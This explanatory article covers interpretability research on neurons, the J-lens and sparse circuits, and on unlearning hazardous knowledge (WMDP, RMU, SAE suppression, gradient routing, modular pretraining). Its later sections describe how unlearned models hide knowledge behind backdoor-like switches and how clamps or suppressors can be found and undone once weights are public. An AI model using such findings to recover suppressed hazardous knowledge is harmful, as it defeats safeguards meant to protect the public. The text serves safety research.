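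### Reading what a neuron adds

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, November 2026) starts its descriptions of neurons from what they contribute to the residual stream, whereas most descriptions start from the text that activates them.

Comparing an output vector directly with the vocabulary vectors, as with "boat" and "car" for the toy neuron, is the simplest way to read it but ignores everything that later layers do. Shone and Dunlap instead use the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced in July 2026. The J-lens estimates how a small change to the stream at one layer affects the stream after the last layer, at the same token and at later ones. Averaging this effect over 1,000 prompts gives a matrix J for each layer. Multiplying a vector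 by J estimates what will reach the end of the network, and the researcher compares that estimate with the vocabulary vectors.

The toy neuron's output vector was (0, 1, −1), so a direct comparison suggests that it promotes "boat" and suppresses "car". Suppose that later layers, on average, add three times the second entry of the stream to the third. The vector then reaches the end as (0, 1, −1 + 3) = (0, 1, 2). According to the J-lens, the neuron promotes both words, and "car" more than "boat".

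The J-lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the network. It also assumes that a large push works like a small one, but Liu's multiplication neuron shows that this assumption can fail. Hewitt's vector produces four behaviours at four different strengths, yet its J-lens reading would be the same at each, because making a vector longer doesn't change which tokens it matches best.

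With this tool, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output vector keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

Their main example is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John", both on a prompt about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and on a prompt about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Its output is much simpler than its input. Someone who looked only at the activating text would see computer security and the Bible, and would probably call the neuron polysemantic. The name "John" doesn't appear in an automated description of when the neuron fires.

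The 1% figure is therefore compatible with the older finding that neurons fire on unrelated things. The share of neurons that add more than one concept may also be higher than 1%. A neuron that adds one concept when its activation is positive and another when it is negative would not count toward the 1%, because it never adds both at once.

The example also shows why a readable neuron may be a poor target for safety work. The neuron has one clear output, "John", but two unrelated facts share that word. A monitor that used this neuron to detect hacking would also react to Bible study, and a developer who switched it off to make the model forget the password cracker might weaken its answer about the Gospel.

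### Neurons as detectors and steering vectors

In Part 2 of the same work, Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons are useful in practice. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search selected the neurons, using a combination of the passages that activate them most, automated descriptions and J-lens readings. Neither method used labelled examples or additional training.

| Task | Comparison | Result for neurons |
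| --- | --- | --- |
| Detecting harmful text | Keyword search or similarity search | Generally better |
| Detecting harmful text | Classifiers trained on labelled examples | Usually worse |
| Steering | Trained methods | About equal |

Trained classifiers probably did better at detection because they can weight many signals at once. The classifiers for biological weapons also lost accuracy when they had to rely on a few features. Neurons would be most useful for detecting a new kind of harm, before anyone has collected enough examples to train a classifier.

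The steering result is more surprising, given how far SAE features fell behind trained methods in AxBench's original test. A neuron needs no extra training, so if it steers as well as a learned direction, there is less reason to build a dictionary of millions of features just for steering. But this comparison tests only sufficiency. Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to examine models trained to forget hazardous knowledge, where the difference between hiding a fact and removing it matters most.

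### Circuits of about a hundred neurons

A small group of neurons might explain a behaviour even if one neuron rarely does. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons that make Llama 3.1 8B choose the right verb in sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars have". They measured how strongly the model preferred the right verb to the wrong one, then tested each group of neurons in two ways.

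Faithfulness is the share of the preference that remains when every neuron outside the group is fixed at its average activation. Completeness is the share that remains when the group is fixed and the other neurons run normally. A perfect group has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. For example, suppose the preference is 4 in the full model and 0 with every neuron fixed. If the group alone gives 3.8, its faithfulness is 0.95. If the model without the group gives 0.2, the group's completeness is 0.05.

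About 100 neurons, roughly 0.02% of the total in this model, were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 came close to perfect on both measures. Niu and colleagues found only one or two neurons for a similar kind of grammar in BERT, which may help explain why turning those off so rarely changed the answer.

Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons, which favoured SAE features over neurons for finding small circuits, measured the neurons incorrectly. Those comparisons used the entries of the vector that a feed-forward layer adds to the residual stream, instead of the activations of the neurons inside the layer. Using activations made the neuron circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better way of estimating each neuron's importance closed the remaining gap with SAE features. Neurons also leave no error term, unlike SAE features.

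Subject-verb agreement is a narrow task with a very regular structure, so even though it fits into 200 neurons, deception or chemistry may not. Arora and colleagues also studied factual questions that take two steps. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a model can go from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. They found small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as getting from a city to its state, and could change the answer by steering them. So even a simple answer can depend on several groups of neurons, each readable but holding only part of what the model needs.

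### Why a readable neuron is not the whole fact

Shone and Dunlap similarly conclude that facts are distributed but still readable. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher could follow how the model reached its answer, often along several paths.

These findings are compatible if a model's recall of a fact depends on the sum of many contributions. For example, a model choosing between "Dublin" and "Cork" as the capital of Ireland might favour "Dublin" by 5 points. Twenty neurons each add half a point for "Dublin", while other parts of the network favour "Cork" and reduce the lead to 5. Each of the 20 neurons is easy to interpret. Some represent Ireland, some represent capital cities, and some simply promote the word "Dublin".

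Switching off one neuron reduces the lead of "Dublin" over "Cork" to 4.5, which hardly changes the model's output. Switching off four reduces the lead to 3 and lowers the probability of "Dublin" from 99.3% to 95.3%. A careful experiment would detect this drop, and a researcher might reasonably call the four "knowledge neurons", but the model would still give the right answer. Switching off 11 neurons is enough to make it answer "Cork", and no fewer will do.

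Adding a wrong answer is much easier. If one neuron favours "Cork" by half a point at its normal activation, raising it to 12 times that level adds 5.5 points, which is enough to overcome the lead. The experiment would look like a complete success, even though all 20 neurons for "Dublin" were still working.

Goodfire could therefore be right that most neurons have one main job, even if no single neuron stores a fact alone. It is easier to see what a neuron contributes when it has one main job, but that doesn't show how many other neurons contribute to the same fact. To delete the fact, a developer would have to find most of the 20, along with any backup neurons.

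## Hazardous knowledge and attempts to remove it

If a model's knowledge of a dangerous subject depended on a few units, a developer could remove it by switching those units off. Researchers have tried this with biology. More often they rely on unlearning, which usually means training a finished model further until it stops giving the right answers on a chosen subject. Unlearning can bring test scores down almost to the level of guessing. But when researchers looked more closely at models that seemed to have lost knowledge, they often found that much of it was still there.

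### A benchmark of nearby questions

A public list of the most dangerous questions and their answers would help the people researchers are worried about, so *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) measures dangerous knowledge indirectly. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The benchmark has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, each covering a precursor, neighbour or component of the knowledge that would do real harm. Academics and consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000, and removed sensitive and export-controlled material.

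Li and colleagues say that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. They are more cautious about high scores, because a model may know many separate facts but be unable to combine them into the steps needed to make a weapon.

A low score is reasonable evidence that an ordinary model lacks hazardous knowledge, but much weaker evidence if the model was trained to score badly. Such a model might forget the answers to the proxy questions and keep the more dangerous facts, which the benchmark leaves out on purpose. It might also lose the ability to pick the right letter. If the correct answers are spread evenly over A, B, C and D, a model that always writes "A" will score 25%, the same as guessing, however much it knows.

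Li and colleagues proposed an unlearning method now usually called RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning). RMU changes the weights in a few layers so that hazardous text produces distorted activations, while activations on ordinary text stay roughly the same. One small model answered "A" 25% of the time before RMU and 62% of the time afterwards.

### Suppressing features for biology

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) reported that figure in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, where they compared RMU with their own method. They tried to remove knowledge of biology from two of Google's Gemma models, each with about 2 billion parameters, by suppressing SAE features.

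They kept only the questions that the older model got right with the four options in every possible order. It had answered 560 of WMDP's 1,273 biology questions correctly, but many of those could have been lucky guesses, and only 172 passed this test. A model that always writes "A" would be right in 6 of the 24 orders, so they counted 6 or fewer as complete unlearning.

Their main example is a feature that fires on text about natural selection, mutation and adaptation. They tested it on a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. Setting the feature to zero made no noticeable difference, and the model still gave the right answer with a probability above 0.99. They then set the activation to negative values wherever the feature fired. The probability of the right answer began to fall at around −10, and by −20 the model was giving one particular wrong answer with a probability above 0.99.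 It got the question wrong in 19 of the 24 possible orderings of the answer options.

The side effects were small. The model did no worse on questions about unrelated subjects such as history and geography, and hardly worse at predicting ordinary web text. Suppressing randomly chosen features that were also active on the question either had no effect or did a lot of damage to the model's other abilities.

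So this feature can change the answer but isn't necessary for it. As with the toxic persona feature, pushing the activation far below zero does more than switch the feature off. The outcome also looks more like steering than forgetting, because a model that had lost the fact should have become unsure, and this one became confident in a false answer. Farrell and colleagues note that destroying knowledge is quite different from replacing it with wrong information, and they don't know which is easier or more desirable.

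Zeroing may have failed because other features carried the same information, or because some of it was in the autoencoder's error term. Suppressing several features at once deals with the first problem. Farrell and colleagues tried this on the newer model, picking features that fired often on hazardous biology text and rarely on Wikipedia. Suppressing 10 to 20 of them made the model get wrong a large share of the questions it had previously answered correctly. Suppressing 10 did less damage to its predictions on web text than suppressing 20 or 50.

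At similar levels of unlearning, intervening on the features harmed the model's answers to unrelated questions more than RMU did, but harmed its predictions on web text less. Farrell and colleagues concluded that either the autoencoders or the way of intervening would have to improve a lot before the method could compete.

In a further control, Farrell and colleagues kept each biology feature as a detector, but whenever it fired they suppressed a random feature instead. This worked much less well in the newer model, so it mattered which feature was suppressed. In the older model, it worked just as well as suppressing the biology feature itself. The biology features in that model may have done little more than detect the subject and trigger a disturbance, and any large disturbance would have worked.

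*Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) is more optimistic about clamping. But clamping of any kind leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the knowledge stays in the model and anyone with a copy can run it without the clamp. The method could still be useful where people can use the model only through the developer's servers.

Changing the weights avoids that weakness. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that separates a model's parameters into parts, looks for those that encode a concept such as Harry Potter or guns, edits them and puts the result back into the model. How researchers choose the part to change may also matter. *Mechanistic Unlearning* reports that how well unlearning lasted differed greatly depending on the method used to choose which components to train. Hase and colleagues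 had found that causal tracing results were almost no help in predicting where an edit would succeed. These findings could both be right, since Hase and colleagues tested whether an edit took effect, not whether it lasted.

### Testing whether a fact is really gone

One way to check whether unlearning has removed facts from a model's weights is to retrain the model on some of those facts and test it on the rest. For example, a model that could once give the birthdays of 100 strangers might get them all wrong after unlearning. Someone then trains it on 80 of the birthdays and asks about the other 20. One stranger's birthday reveals nothing about another's, so if the information is gone, the training can't help with those 20. If the model now gets most of them right, those birthdays must still have been in the weights after unlearning.

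Deeb and Roger published a test of this kind in October 2024, which Roger summarises in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*. Accuracy on the facts they had held back returned to 88% of its level before unlearning, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on more recent work by Anthropic.

The test relies on the facts being independent. If the 100 people included pairs of twins, training the model on one twin's birthday would help it answer for the other, and it would seem to have kept information it had lost. Facts about a science are much more connected than birthdays, so researchers have to choose them carefully.

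A few months earlier, Arditi and Chughtai (2024) had found in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* that RMU works mostly by flooding the residual stream with "junk" when the text is hazardous, which makes the model incoherent. When they undid much of this, the model recovered a significant part of its hazardous knowledge, but not all of it. RMU may also have removed some of the knowledge, or their repair may have been incomplete.

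### Twenty-three models that seemed to have forgotten

In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap applied their work on neurons to publicly available models that other researchers had trained to forget the cybersecurity part of WMDP. They compared each neuron with the same neuron in the original model and concluded that most of the training methods "appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it".

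The detailed figures here come from 凤凰网. The researchers tested 23 unlearned models on 1,987 questions. Some models scored close to 25% on the usual version, in which the model picks a letter. The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the four answers. Of the 23 models, 14 still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions that the model had got right before unlearning.

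An invented example shows how both results can be true of one model. Each row gives the probability of the full text of an answer, and answer 1 is correct:

| | Before unlearning | After unlearning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer 1 | 8% | 0.08% |
| Answer 2 | 2% | 0.02% |
| Answer 3 | 1% | 0.01% |
| Answer 4 | 1% | 0.01% |

Unlearning has made every answer a hundred times less likely, so a user would almost never see the right one. But the right answer is still four times as likely as the next most likely one, as it was before unlearning, so the model still has the information that distinguishes it from the others.

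Ranking is also an imperfect test of knowledge. The correct answer can be more probable because it is better worded or sounds more sensible, so a model that knew nothing about the subject could score above the 25% expected from guessing. The best comparison would be a similar model that had never trained on the material. Still, wording alone seems unlikely to put the right answer first on more than half the questions in 14 models.

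The nine other models may not have lost more knowledge. The researchers found two ways in which unlearning hid the answers, and one of them can also make the ranking unreliable.

In some models, unlearning had created something like a backdoor triggered by text about cybersecurity. When the model reads such text, a disturbance spreads through its computation, much like the junk that Arditi and Chughtai found after RMU. The model may then be unable to rank the answers correctly, even though the weights still contain whatever it used to rank them. According to 凤凰网, the methods that looked most successful on the ordinary test worked this way. This is a concern because a developer who compared methods by their test scores would have chosen these.

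In other models, the computation ran almost normally and the correct answer seemed to emerge partway through the network, but something near the end suppressed it. This happened after gradient ascent, which trains a model to predict the hazardous text badly, and after three other methods. Neurons that had been active on all kinds of text typically became 3 to 50 times as active.

The researchers recovered suppressed answers even in models that had ranked the right answer first on fewer than half of the questions, so failing both tests does not prove that the knowledge is gone.

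Other researchers have reached similar conclusions without looking inside the model. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes a controlled study in which models passed standard tests of forgetting but could still be made to recall the material when the researchers varied the questions and used strategic prompts.

### A small switch can hide a lot of knowledge

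In several of the 23 models, very few neurons accounted for much of the suppression. This doesn't imply that the knowledge is also in very few neurons.

Suppose that 200 neurons each add 0.05 to the score of a correct answer, giving it a lead of 10 over the wrong ones. Unlearning changes only one other neuron, which now subtracts 12 from that score whenever the text is about computer security, so the model stops giving the correct answer. Reversing that change restores the full lead of 10. This one neuron can therefore control whether the model gives the answer, even though it contributed nothing to the answer's lead.

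A switch that works by disruption can be even smaller relative to the knowledge it hides, because a neuron that scrambles the computation can block a thousand facts with the same push. Blocking each fact by pushing against its answer might take a thousand different pushes.

In Shone and Dunlap's other experiments, removing a single fact meant changing between 44 and 273 neurons for 15 of the 18 facts tested, according to 凤凰网. When they intervened on the neurons behind the authorship of *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Borges instead of García Márquez. One might expect this from real removal, since the model had lost the specific fact and gave an answer that fit what it still had, that the book was a famous Latin American novel. By contrast, most of the 23 unlearned models still favoured the correct answer.

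A switch that hides hazardous knowledge still offers some protection when people can use a model only through a company's servers. The knowledge is harder to get at, and the company can add other safeguards. The switch offers much less protection once the weights are public, because anyone can then look for it.

### Training knowledge into a part that can be deleted

Unlearning may come too late to remove a capability. *Bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning* argues that training distributes what people see as one capability across the weights, in whatever way was useful for prediction, rather than storing it in a separate module. Removing it would mean reorganising much of what the model has learned, and there is no reason to expect that to be easy. On this view, most unlearning can only suppress behaviour.

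The argument applies to models that have already learned the material through ordinary training. A developer who controls the original training could instead choose where in the model the knowledge is stored. Cloud and colleagues (2024) proposed a method for this called gradient routing. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov, Cloud and colleagues tested an improved version by training a model on Wikipedia and then removing what it had learned about biology.

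They reserved a small part of every layer for biology, consisting of 64 of the 4,096 neurons and one of the 32 attention heads. What happened next depended on the label of the training text:

| Training text | Parts that process it | Parts that learn from it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labelled as biology | Whole network | Reserved part only |
| Labelled as another subject | Everything except the reserved part | Everything except the reserved part |
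| Unlabelled | Whole network | Whole network |

After training, they set the reserved part to zero.

A calculation with two weights shows why training only reserved weights on hazardous text makes the knowledge removable. Suppose the model's output is the sum of a general weight and a reserved weight, and the correct output for a biology text is 10. Training on other texts has already brought the general weight to 6, and the reserved weight is 0. Ordinary training corrects the error of 4 by raising both weights equally, to 8 and 2. Deleting the reserved weight then leaves an output of 8, so half of what the model learned from the text remains. If only the reserved weight can change, it rises to 4, and deleting it returns the output to 6, its value before training on the text.

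The same example suggests why the method can work when some labels are missing. Once the reserved weight is 4, the model already gives the correct output for this biology text. If the text appears again without a label, training is free to change the general weight but has no error to correct, so the weight stays the same. Real training is more complicated, but Shilov and colleagues found that unlabelled examples of the unwanted material mostly changed the reserved part.

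In a separate experiment, the researchers measured how much of the knowledge they wanted to delete had leaked into the rest of the network. They trained a small model on stories in English and Spanish, leaving a fifth of the Spanish text (about 144 million tokens) unlabelled, and then tried to remove the Spanish. After the deletion, the model performed as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, so the leakage was equivalent to about 0.7% of the unlabelled text. Leakage fell as the models got larger, though the largest had only 64 million parameters.

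### What the method removed, and what it cost

An alternative is data filtering, which means leaving the unwanted text out of the training data. Shilov and colleagues compared their 254-million-parameter Wikipedia model with two others, one trained without the biology articles and one trained without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental science. All three had the same number of training steps.

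After the deletion, their model was worse at predicting biology text than either filtered model. It did better on medicine, chemistry and environmental science than the strictly filtered model, which had never seen those articles. One likely reason is that medical articles contain some biology, which the weaker filter lets through and the reserved part can partly absorb.

The model was slightly worse at subjects unrelated to biology, performing about as well as an ordinary model trained with 5% or 6% less computing power. Filtering did not cause this loss, because the extra steps were used to train the filtered models on other subjects.

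To test whether the knowledge of biology was gone or only hidden, the researchers retrained each model on a mix of biology and other text until it predicted biology text as well as a model that had never lost that knowledge.

| How the biology was removed | Biology text needed to relearn it |
| --- | --- |
| RMU, after training | 13 million tokens |
| Leaving out biology | 85 million tokens |
| Leaving out biology and related subjects | 92 million tokens |
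| Gradient routing | 92 million tokens |

The original training data contained roughly 137 million tokens of biology (3.7% of 3.7 billion). The model with the deleted part needed about two-thirds of that amount, while the RMU model needed less than a tenth. This is good evidence that RMU had left most of the knowledge in place and that gradient routing had not.

Some of the resistance may come from the model being slightly worse in general. To check this, Shilov and colleagues stopped training filtered models early, so that their general ability matched that of the new model, and then retrained them. In the later stages of retraining, the new model did about the same as the one trained without biology articles. Its advantage over plain filtering is therefore doubtful, but its advantage over RMU is far too large to be explained by weaker general ability.

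These models were too small to give meaningful results on WMDP, so nobody knows how well the method would have worked on it. General biology is also a much broader and more common subject than the hazardous facts a developer would want to remove.

### One module for each dangerous subject

Later work tested the idea on larger models and on subjects closer to the real concern. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave an 800-million-parameter model four removable modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, a stand-in for specialised code. Each module can be switched on or off, so one training run gives 16 versions. A developer could offer a version without virology to the public and one with it to a vaccine laboratory. Li and colleagues had suggested a similar arrangement for unlearned models,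 with the original available to approved researchers.

The separation was less strict than in the Wikipedia experiment. The general part of the network also learned from about half of the batches of specialised text, which makes the model better at the subject when the module is on but also means it retains more knowledge of the subject when the module is off.

Roland and colleagues measure a model's knowledge by comparing it with an ordinary model trained on everything. A score of 0.6 on virology means the model predicts virology text as well as the ordinary model did after 60% of its training. In an early test on children's stories, the model scored 0.95 on subjects whose modules were on, and separately trained filtered models scored 0.96. On one subject whose module was off, the model scored 0.61, compared with 0.65 for filtering.

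The model can still score 0.61 on a subject it is supposed to have lost, partly because much of the skill needed to predict, for example, a story about aliens is needed to predict any story. Removing a module leaves that general skill intact. For the same reason, the score can't show whether the model has lost a particular dangerous fact. Roland and colleagues suggest that general language skill accounts for less of the score in larger models. In their tests from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the gap between kept and removed subjects grew with model size, though they trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes.

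With the modules off, the 800-million-parameter model also resisted retraining on a small sample of the missing subject (about half a million tokens) about as well as the filtered models did. Retraining mostly reversed MaxEnt, an unlearning method. The researchers expect that an attacker with much more data could recover some of the knowledge, as with filtered models.

The modules' advantage was clearest when half of the training data had no labels. Removed subjects scored 0.60 with the modules and 0.85 with filtering, which had let all the unlabelled material through. Labels are never perfect in practice, so this advantage may matter more than the small differences between the methods when every label is correct.

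Setting a module to zero removes much of the model's ability in that module's subject, because training put the ability there. Setting a biology feature to zero in Gemma did not have this effect. The module result shows that knowledge can be local in a language model, but it is no evidence that knowledge is local in models trained in the usual way.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the results as preliminary. The company has not applied the method to any Claude model and is not sure it ever will. Some dangerous knowledge may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate the two. Deleting a module also doesn't prevent someone from supplying the missing information in a prompt, and Shilov and colleagues expect that the model could still use it.
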